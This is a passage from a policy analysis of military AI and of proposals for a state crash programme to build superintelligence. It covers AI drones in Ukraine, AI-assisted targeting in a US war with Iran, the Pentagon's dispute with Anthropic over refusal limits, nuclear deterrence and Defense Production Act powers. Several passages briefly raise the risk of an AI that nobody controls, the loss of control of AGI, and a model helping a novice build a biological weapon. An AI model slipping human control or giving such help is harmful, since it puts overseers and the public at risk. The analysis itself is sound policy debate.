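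The software then moved to bigger aircraft. According to Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, its large-scale use began on FPV drones in 2025 and on fixed-wing drones in the spring of 2026. The fixed-wing drones attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. One of them is the Hornet, made by an American company founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months to early September, mostly with AI guidance, according to a defence source cited by Rozouvan in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*.

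A person still chooses the target in nearly all cases. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which a Fourth Law pilot selected a car, let go of the controls and watched the drone fly into it. The drone's software takes over for at most the last 500 metres. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert says full autonomy would be riskier because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone might make an error on the way and threaten friendly troops or civilians.

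### How much faster development has become

These dates allow a rough check of the claim that the war has cut development cycles from years to months. Updates are fast. Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that identifies aircraft by sound, needs about a week to collect recordings of a new type of drone, and its engineers then update every station remotely. Fitting an autonomy kit to an unfamiliar drone takes several weeks to a month. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, more than six a day, according to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

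New capabilities take longer. Russian jamming defeated Skydio's older drone in 2022, and the company's staff made over 30 visits to Ukraine by 2024 while developing its replacement. Last-stretch guidance took about three years to reach large-scale use after the need became obvious, although the tracking method already existed. That is still quick for a military purchase, but cycles of weeks or months mostly involve retraining and refitting, and a planner who assumed that shorter timescale for a wholly new technology would expect too much.

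### Faster targeting in the war over Iran

The war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026 offers less evidence that war speeds up AI development, but it does show AI speeding up an air campaign. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. They relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence into a ranked list of possible targets. Maven used Anthropic's Claude as a reasoning layer.

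According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said AI had reduced work that once took hours or days to seconds. An air force general credited AI with getting threat warnings to pilots in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. These are the officers' own accounts. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance when Newsmax asked them for *AI at War* (2026).

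Almost all of the development came before the war. The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. According to a Washington Post report summarised in Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), military planners had spent about a year making Maven combined with Claude an everyday tool. The war was the first large campaign to use the two together, and other governments could see what the combination did.

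The Iran war also showed the limits of military AI. According to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Cooper had reportedly told Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking American forces in late November. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news outlets, which blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

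### From smaller wars to great-power competition

Kristina Kempkey, Seán Boddy and Catherine Ge-Wang argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars speed up competition in military AI between great powers. By smaller wars they mean all wars except those between great powers, including the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Armies in these wars develop AI under combat conditions that no test range can reproduce. The know-how then spreads to allies and armed groups, and rivals who have seen the weapons work want their own.

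The three writers set out to test a common assumption, that smaller wars matter far less than great-power war as a source of catastrophe. Their alternative is that the two lie within a factor of ten. For the arms-competition route they use a product of three terms:

*P* = *E* × *C* × *W*

Here *P* is the chance of a great-power war, *C* is how often great powers get into a crisis, *W* is the chance that a crisis turns into war, and *E* is a multiplier for the effect of smaller wars, where 1 means no effect. If *C* × *W* came to 2 per cent a decade, for instance, an *E* of 1.25 would raise the risk to 2.5 per cent.

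Kempkey and colleagues use case studies and earlier research to judge whether *E* rises or falls, without estimating its value. They express their confidence on a scale used by British intelligence analysts, which matches words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. They consider it close to certain that smaller wars speed the development and spread of military AI, and likely that arms competition will intensify. They call the resulting rise in the risk of great-power war plausible but uncertain, and possibly modest.

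Their evidence for the spread is good. China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that builds Iranian-designed drones. Iran passes on what it learns to the Houthis and Hezbollah. Later events also fit. According to Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset*, by October 2026 Russia's defence ministry was giving drone developers access to combat footage for training AI, much as Ukraine's ministry does. The Pentagon has ordered 1,320 more attack drones from a Ukrainian company.

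The link between that spread and a great-power race is weaker. Kempkey and colleagues accept that much of today's spending on autonomous weapons may owe little to any particular war. They also cite the analyst Paul Scharre, who argued in 2021 that military AI budgets were growing far too slowly to count as an arms race. Armies may also learn little from each other's wars. The Australian Army Research Centre found that the lessons other countries draw from Ukraine are unstructured and fragmented. Cheap drones have also made massed tank attacks prohibitively expensive, which favours the defender. If AI continues to favour defenders, states will have less reason to fear a surprise attack, and therefore less reason to race.

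Their method may count the spread of AI more than once, because it appears in several of their routes to catastrophe. Every route also assumes that weaker states and armed groups will get hold of capable AI. In their leading case, a great power is fighting directly. A civil war without one, and without engineers from abroad, would probably advance military AI much less.

### Whether frontier models gain anything

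Whether wartime demand speeds up general AI or only narrow AI matters a great deal to the case for a Manhattan-style project. Ukraine's drones suggest that it speeds up the narrow kind. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that the software on his drones is "very different" from the AI that powers Claude, and compared the drones to calculators. Ukrainian developers train small models on small datasets so that the software can run on cheap chips and be updated quickly.

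Ukrainian engineers also build on free computer-vision software, and Russia's Lancet drones carry commercial Nvidia computers. Azhnyuk's earlier company made pet cameras. Military AI in Ukraine has therefore drawn mainly on civilian research, and the large gains came from adapting existing technology to conditions at the front.

Maven is different because it uses a frontier model. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 to help it use AI in national security work. Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company had been supplying Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, since March. The terms for military users allowed work that ordinary customers could not do, including offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S.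 District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The Pentagon has mostly asked for access to AI models and fewer restrictions on their use. It wanted the models on its classified networks and the freedom to use them for any lawful purpose. It also asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", according to records disclosed through a lawsuit (described in Biddle (2026), *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). A company can meet these requests by adapting a model it already has, so they would let the military use frontier AI more freely without speeding up the next model.

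### The dispute with Anthropic

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI made possible. The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the military used the model.

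On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" to Anthropic's executives and gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make the company provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, hours before the bombing of Iran began, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. The military kept using Claude in the war because it had no replacement ready.

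Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want to manage the supply of vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The judge noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger.

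The appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, while the law in the California case requires an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. Good intentions were no defence, the majority said, because the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

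That reasoning could apply to every frontier lab, since they all train their models to refuse some requests. On 13 October, Anthropic made a similar point when it asked the full court to rehear the case, saying that the ruling extended a law against hostile foreigners to every government contractor (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November, the government urged the court to deny the request. Until the judges decide, a lab that sells to the Pentagon has a reason to train its models to refuse less.

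Competition between the labs has weakened their resistance too. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees protested the company's work on Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. In the spring of 2026 hundreds of its employees objected to classified work, but Google and seven other companies then agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). OpenAI, another of the eight, had said in March that its technology would not direct autonomous weapons or carry out mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic would not give up similar limits, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, called such guardrails negotiable.

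The dispute also offers a rough test of how much frontier development depends on the military. Anthropic said the blacklisting had cost it billions of dollars in business, far more than the Pentagon agreement was worth, yet nine months later it had the strongest public model. The government was discussing work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos, even while defending the ban in court. If military contracts were driving frontier development, losing them should have set Anthropic back. But one company's experience cannot settle the question, particularly as Claude remained in military systems for months after the order.

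## The case for a state crash programme to build superintelligence

Military contracts have so far given armies access to frontier AI without doing much to advance it. Advocates of a state programme want the government to take charge of the frontier itself. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence is near.
2. The first state to have it would gain a decisive military advantage.
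3. A rival that got there first, above all China, would use that advantage.
4. Private companies cannot keep superintelligence safe from spies and should not command it.
5. The state must therefore build it first.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them hold would be about 24 per cent. Advocates can answer that 24 per cent is enough, because a country should do a great deal to remove even a small risk of living under a rival's domination. But by the same reasoning, small risks that the programme itself would create also matter, such as a war or an AI that nobody controls. The argument also depends on a state programme building superintelligence sooner than the companies would, and on the government being able to control what it built.

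### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the OpenAI team that worked on controlling superhuman AI, makes the fullest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays he published in June 2024. In one of them, *The Project*, he predicts that the American government will end up running the effort to build superintelligence. He has since started a fund that invests in AI, so he has a financial interest in the subject.

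Aschenbrenner expected this to happen much as the response to Covid did. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in power took the virus seriously, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved emergency spending worth more than a tenth of the economy. He thought the government would respond to AI just as suddenly after a few more leaps in ability and a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI that helped a novice make a biological weapon. Around 2026 or 2027, he predicted, officials would start asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI.

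Aschenbrenner expected the project to be under way by "late 26/27/28". A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. He thought the government might work with the labs as the Pentagon does with Boeing, or form a joint venture with them and cloud companies, but he did not expect it to nationalise the labs outright. An intelligence explosion would follow in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

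As of December 2026, the technical part of this forecast has held up well. Coding agents do much of the AI developers' programming. Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts now say superintelligence may arrive as soon as next year.

The political part has gone differently. Some members of Congress are alarmed, but the loudest want to stop the race. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* quotes Representative Yassamin Ansari calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. The White House has preferred voluntary agreements. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI #197* records that in early December federal agencies and eight large technology companies were jointly urging a rapid move to new encryption. This is close cooperation but nothing like a merger. The government has even tried to push Anthropic, which makes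 the strongest public model, out of federal work.

Aschenbrenner's prediction runs until the end of 2028, so events have not refuted it. They may never clearly do so, because the agreements that eight companies already have with the Pentagon could count as an arrangement like Boeing's. His more specific predictions are a fairer test, and so far nobody has announced merged labs, a secure site for the researchers or trillions of dollars from Congress.

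Support for a government takeover has also come from the left. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not own. His argument is more about Elon Musk and Sam Altman than about China.

### His reasons for wanting it

Aschenbrenner admits that a government project could be inevitable and still turn out badly. But he argues that if the government will step in anyway, it would be better to do so a couple of years before an intelligence explosion than in the middle of one. This argument works only if the project is close to certain. If it is merely possible, starting early makes it more likely, so supporters have to show that the project itself is a good idea.

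He thinks a state project would be better than leaving the work to private companies, partly because China could steal their models. He believes only a state can provide the guards, vetting and monitored workplaces needed to prevent this. He also thinks no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world.

Aschenbrenner's less familiar argument is that a single government project would be safer than competing companies. The companies would feel pressure to rush through an intelligence explosion, because any that stopped to examine a worrying result would fall behind. A single project with a clear lead could give up some of it, for instance by delaying a training run for three months while researchers worked out whether the last system was trustworthy. Aschenbrenner says he is not confident that a government project would handle such decisions well, only that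 start-ups would do worse. The argument depends on the project having a real lead, which would shrink if the programme prompted rivals to hurry.

Aschenbrenner also suggests bringing Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries into the project, much as Churchill and Roosevelt agreed to pool their atomic research in the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943. Other states, including dictatorships, would get a share of the civilian benefits if they gave up building superintelligence themselves. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take a similar view of the stakes but expect rivals to sabotage any solo bid for dominance.

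### What the commission asked for

In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essays appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Congress set up the twelve-member commission in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China. The proposal was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all twelve commissioners voted to approve.

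The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. By most definitions such systems would be superintelligent, so the commission was asking for more than the term AGI suggests.

It asked Congress to give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also asked Congress to direct the Secretary of Defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the higher of the two priority ratings that the government can attach to its orders. Companies must fill DX-rated orders before any others.

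Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, wrote in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that this would give the government first claim on every AI chip Nvidia sold, the chips already in American data centres, the companies' models and industrial transformers. The government could not seize private property, but Ball thought the power came close to government command of anything the project needed. The cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

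The commission gave almost no reasons for its proposal and named no budget, deadline or leader. Ball could not find the terms "AGI" or "Manhattan Project" elsewhere in the nearly 800-page report, although one chapter covers the contest with China in AI. According to that chapter's summary, the United States leads in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power, but China is making rapid progress. The closest the summary comes to a justification is a general claim that whichever country leads in key technologies will tip the balance of power.

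Ball suspected that some of the commissioners or staff had inserted the recommendation to test the reaction to it. Its wording did not match the rest, and the text he quoted had AI "usurp" the sharpest human minds, where the commission's executive summary has "surpass". One commissioner, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) the following February that he had proposed the idea himself, which partly supports Ball's suspicion.

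Kuiken also gave the reasons missing from the report. He wanted the United States to move first, and he had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, rather than wait for the intelligence agencies to discover it. This is reasonable as insurance, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just startled Washington with a strong model. But the same argument could be made whatever the evidence showed, so Congress cannot use it to decide how much insurance to buy.

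When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one. His reply addresses who should own AGI if someone can control it, but not the risk of losing control. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, argued that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change often shift the global balance of power. Helberg was then advising the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the Pentagon.

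Ball pointed out that the commission had not asked whether the government would merge the labs, who would choose between their technical approaches if it did, whether the many foreigners on their staff could take part, or whether the public would get to use the result. He also doubted that the United States would win a race run by governments, because China could gather its chips in one place and, by one analyst's estimate, build a gigawatt data centre in six months.

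One of his doubts now looks mistaken. In 2024 he expected the next generation of large models to disappoint, but two years later some experts think superintelligence could be a year away. His complaint about the missing reasons still holds, and no such programme has followed.

### How near superintelligence is

Doubting the dates was easier in 2024, when Kannegieter (2024) objected in Lawfare that Aschenbrenner's claims about imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The debate has since moved towards Aschenbrenner's view. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta and co-wrote the paper with Hendrycks, announced that superintelligence was arriving. The researcher Geoffrey Hinton said Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. Wang and Hinton know the technology well, but such forecasts are hard to check until the date has passed.

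A crash programme makes most sense if superintelligence is roughly three to ten years away, or if the government can take over working labs without slowing them down. Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush to go ahead with the atomic bomb in October 1941, and the first test came three years and nine months later. At that pace, a programme that Congress approved in January 2027 would finish in October 2030. If superintelligence comes in 2027, companies will build it while the government is still setting up the programme. If it takes until the 2040s, a crash programme is unnecessary.

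### Defensive uses and offensive uses

Aschenbrenner puts defence first. A rival with superhuman hackers could break into power grids and military networks, so the United States would use its own AI to find and repair flaws in the same software before an attacker got in. He also fears stealthy drone swarms that could destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it launched them, and advances in biology that others could turn into weapons. In each case, the state would build countermeasures invented by superintelligence in time to stop the threat.

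These uses need a much smaller lead than domination does. To protect its networks, a country needs AI about as good as the attacker's at about the same time, and it could share most of the repairs with allies. A government with purely defensive aims could therefore settle for staying close to the frontier, unless it thought that even a few months of exposure would be fatal. Aschenbrenner also wants the United States to use its lead to stop Russia, North Korea and Iran from developing weapons with superintelligence of their own, which would take coercion.

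The offensive claims start from the intelligence explosion. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how the leader could then pull away, interfere with rivals' AI, and build economic, industrial and finally military superiority, perhaps including weapons nobody has yet imagined. In his essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He imagines an army going from horses and trenches to nuclear missiles in less than a decade.

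Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991. Against a country that has them, better tanks and drones are not enough for a decisive military advantage, because the loser can still destroy the winner's cities. Such an advantage over China or Russia would require a first strike that destroyed nearly all its nuclear weapons, or defences that stopped nearly all those launched, or both.

Suppose the rival has 300 nuclear weapons and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one. On average three survive, and the chance of destroying all 300 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If missile defences then stop nine out of ten survivors, the chance that nothing gets through rises to 74 per cent, which still leaves the attacker with a one-in-four risk of a nuclear explosion on its territory. These figures assume that failures are independent. In practice, a single mistake, such as losing track of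 one class of submarine, could leave dozens of weapons intact.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

The political scientist James Fearon argues that no AI, from today's models to superintelligence, will change this. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025).

Fearon argues that nuclear weapons matter because a country can use them on an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet no one can safely invade it. The stronger side usually wins a war between countries without nuclear weapons. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.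 AI could make the United States far richer and better armed without changing how such crises work.

To escape nuclear retaliation, a state would need to find and destroy a rival's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores of weapons, all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them on the real target. Fearon doubts that any computer could reliably estimate the chance of success. Some limits apply to any intelligence. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to choose a line of attack, an AI that cannot see the coin cannot know the choice.

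The defender also has many cheap ways to respond. It can add decoys, keep bombers in the air, cut its command systems off from outside networks and program its missiles before launch so there is no signal to hijack. If submarines became easy to find in the open sea, the United States could keep some in Lake Superior and Russia some in Lake Baikal. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle in small bombs, as traffickers do with drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worries about American missile defences.

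Fearon compares some claims about AI to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players invent the rules as they go. If people can answer every proposed countermeasure by imagining a cleverer AI, no defence can work. But then racing to build such an AI would be a bad idea too, he argues, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with that much power. This is awkward for Aschenbrenner, who wants an AI strong enough to overturn the military balance but still answerable to courts and Congress.

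Several writers think Fearon underestimates how fast the leader in AI could move. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The country with the best AI could then build the sensors and missiles for a counterforce strike (one aimed at nuclear weapons rather than cities) before a weaker rival could respond. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, accepts that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly but expects the side with better AI to find ways around them even faster. He adds that more accurate missiles could carry very small warheads, which might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to consider a strike.

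An OpenAI paper on international security gives a more concrete example, which assumes for the sake of discussion that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. The field would then make a century's progress by 2040, before the United States had sent out the last of its twelve new Columbia-class missile submarines, which depend on staying hidden.

The disagreement is therefore about whether the leader can turn new science into working hardware faster than the defender can build countermeasures. Most of Fearon's countermeasures, such as decoys, extra launchers and bombers on patrol, need no new science. They depend on money and on noticing the danger in time, and a rival would probably notice satellites and interceptors going up in the numbers that a disarming strike requires. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*,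 Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that the advantage from an AI lead is limited as long as the other side can strike back.

The present gap is also much shorter than the one to three years in the Gulf War comparison. Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. An intelligence explosion could make a seven-month lead equivalent to one of many years, and the danger to deterrence depends heavily on that happening.

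Fearon grants that AI could weaken existing nuclear forces enough to start a costly arms race. He also allows that it could help an attacker take territory that the defender would not risk nuclear war over, and that a one-sided advantage in hacking could greatly help conventional operations for a while. He mentions a Chinese attack on Taiwan, which an American government might well think worth preventing. But preventing it would gain the United States less than world dominance would, and would require drones, missiles and secure communications as much as superintelligence.

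His argument weakens the fear of a Chinese victory as much as the hope of an American one. The United States has several times as many nuclear warheads as China, so if deterrence protects China from an American superintelligence, it should protect America from a Chinese one. Someone who believes that losing the race would mean conquest has to believe that China could disable the larger American arsenal. The premise that a rival would use its advantage also assumes that it would have one, which is a separate question from China's aims. Leaders may not see it this way. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that what they believe about AI will matter more than what it can do.

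### How quickly armies absorb a new technology

Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe raise a different doubt about the military premise. In *Engines of power* (2023), they point out that theories of military innovation mostly study particular weapons, such as aircraft carriers and nuclear bombs. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, like steam engines, electricity and computers, and that such technologies change warfare broadly but slowly.

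Their main case is electricity from the mid-nineteenth century to the mid-twentieth. Armies strung telegraph wires in the 1850s and 1860s, but radar and battlefield radio arrived in large numbers only in the Second World War. Much of the effect was indirect, since electricity changed factories, which then produced better weapons. Success depended on a broad electrical industry with enough engineers, and on an army that could draw on it.

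This implies that a few months' lead in a secret laboratory would matter less than having many companies, engineers and officers who know how to use AI. It is also fairly good news for the United States, which has the strongest AI industry. Ding and Dafoe reject the common view that general technologies spread quickly and even out the balance between armies. A leading army with strong links to its civilian industry may instead extend its advantage. The United States could lose some of that benefit if a crash programme took the best people out of civilian work.

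Recent wars offer evidence for both sides. Maven took nine years to reach a major campaign, but combining it with Claude took about one year, and Ukraine's last-stretch guidance took about three to reach mass use. These intervals are all far shorter than the time electricity took to spread, partly because software can be distributed faster than wires can be laid. Aschenbrenner would add that earlier technologies spread slowly because people had to learn how to use them, whereas superintelligence could do much of the learning itself.

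Fearon in effect replies that even brilliant designs take time to get through factories, budgets and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree. Robots might eventually remove some of those delays. Still, the delays seem likely to give rivals time to respond to most new weapons, though perhaps not to a sudden advance in hacking, which needs no factory.

### The comparison with the Manhattan Project

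The comparison with the bomb has spread well beyond the commission. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department runs the old bomb laboratories, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) writes in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear weapons appear to have prevailed over at least fifty other analogies for AI, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials.

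The comparison with the Manhattan Project is apt in some ways. Building superintelligence, like building the bomb, needs enormous plants, vast amounts of power and a small group of experts. In both cases, a few scientists saw the danger early and had trouble getting attention. Aschenbrenner recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and had to wait months for it. The Manhattan Project also shows that a government can move from neglect to total commitment in about two years.

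Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy is useful in one other way, because it shows the danger of letting one person make enormous decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with this. The head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a model that others may misuse. Aschenbrenner draws the opposite lesson and treats the nuclear chain of command as the example AI should follow.

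The differences are larger. The Manhattan Project had one product, the bomb, which a country either had or did not. Even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI's strategic value instead rises by degrees, so there may be no single moment when somebody wins. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) likens AI to the combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank. Ball asked how sensible a Manhattan Project for electricity would sound. Superintelligence might be the exception if the first system to improve itself quickly left all the others behind. The comparison with the Manhattan Project depends on that possibility more than the people who make it usually admit.

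Ownership is another difference between AI and the Manhattan Project. In 1942 hardly anyone outside the government had a reason to pay for a uranium plant. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, notes that private companies have most of the people, patents and money in AI, and that they are competing for a huge market. A government that wanted to own the project would have to buy them out or compel them. Ackerman would welcome that, but the companies' shareholders and many of their staff would not.

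The public already uses AI, whereas nobody outside the laboratories was using fission in 1942. Gibbons quotes two experts who say the nuclear world has no equivalent to the public release of a powerful, general-purpose tool that its users can improve. Aschenbrenner answers that civilian uses would come after the dangerous period, just as nuclear power and the jet airliner came after military projects. But a state programme would begin with companies that already sell AI to the public. It would have to either let those sales continue, which would reveal a good deal about its progress, or stop them and lose the revenue that pays for much of the research.

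Advocates seldom mention that Germany, the other competitor in the original race, decided against a crash effort in June 1942. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), it did so because its officials thought a bomb would take three or four years and the materials were needed elsewhere. The Americans did not know this and carried on at full speed. The Manhattan Project is therefore a poor precedent for assuming that China is racing now, which needs its own evidence.

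Aschenbrenner's second wartime example, the B-29 bomber, fits his proposal better. The B-29 cost more than the Manhattan Project, and Boeing designed it under contract. The company kept its engineers, went on to build the B-47 and B-52 with the military, and used what it had learned for the 707 airliner. Kuiken also described the commission's programme as a set of contracts with industry. Such a programme would leave most of the work with the companies already doing it, so its value would depend on how much further the government's money, chips and legal powers would take them.

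## What a state programme could add to private AI development

American AI companies already have plenty of money and chips, so a state programme would have to offer something they cannot get themselves. Advocates point to long contracts, the legal power to put government orders ahead of everyone else's, faster permits for power plants, and the ability to pool several companies' chips. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated for Epoch AI that a programme with these advantages could train a model by the end of 2027 with about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. Since the estimate was published in July 2025, the companies have found money on that scale themselves.

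### The legal powers

The most useful law for such a programme is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Three parts of it are still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026):

- Title I lets the president make companies accept government contracts and fill them before other work.
- Title III lets him pay companies to expand production, through loans, loan guarantees, subsidies and promises to buy what a new factory makes.
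- Title VII lets the government arrange voluntary agreements among companies, including rivals.

The DX rating that the commission wanted for AI comes under Title I. The Department of Defense (2022) puts the lower rating, DO, on the vast majority of its contracts, and suppliers must fill DO orders before ordinary commercial ones if they could not otherwise deliver them on time. Only the Secretary of Defense can approve a DX rating, and the Navy's purchasing rules, *Subpart 5211.6*, reserve it for a short list that includes Trident missile submarines, missile defence and the president's helicopters.

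According to the Department of Energy's *DOE O 544.1B* (2026), a supplier must fill a rated order even if that means letting down existing customers. Suppose Nvidia expects to deliver ten million chips next year and has sold them all to cloud companies. If the Pentagon places a DX order for four million, Nvidia has to deliver those first, and the cloud companies share the other six million. The programme gets its chips quickly, but the country has no more chips than before. The rating also binds only American companies, and most advanced chip factories are in Taiwan.

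Before using Title I, the president has to find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not get it otherwise without badly disrupting the civilian market. AI chips would probably qualify. A bill that a House committee approved by 41 votes to none in April 2026 would limit the use of Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A superintelligence programme would then need an emergency declaration, which presidents make fairly often but in public.

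Nobody knows how much Title I of the Defense Production Act allows the government to demand of an AI company. In September 2026 President Trump said that the act and other existing laws already let the government rein in AI. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports experts' warnings that nobody had tried such laws on frontier models. An order for chips would be routine, but an order to hand over a model's weights, or to train a new model to the government's specification, would almost certainly be challenged in court.

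The original Title II of the Defense Production Act let the government requisition private property, but that power lapsed on 30 June 1953, according to testimony by the Congressional Research Service (2024). Berg and Ho overlooked this when they wrote that the government could use the act to requisition power plants for an AI project. The government could still try to put the project first in line for a plant's electricity.

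Title III has the opposite problem, with broad powers but a small budget. Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for the act since the 2020 fiscal year, mostly for the pandemic. Spending the same share of the economy as the Apollo Moon programme did at its peak would cost about $244 billion a year today, so $13.1 billion would cover less than three weeks. The Pentagon has asked for $30.4 billion for 2027, with over 60 per cent of it for chemicals, critical materials, and missiles and munitions. Purchases or subsidies of more than $50 million to fix a single shortage also normally need an act of Congress.

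Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives the expiry date for those provisions as 30 September 2026, after an earlier extension from January. By mid-September the date had moved to December, so the powers a state programme would rely on could lapse within weeks unless Congress renews them.

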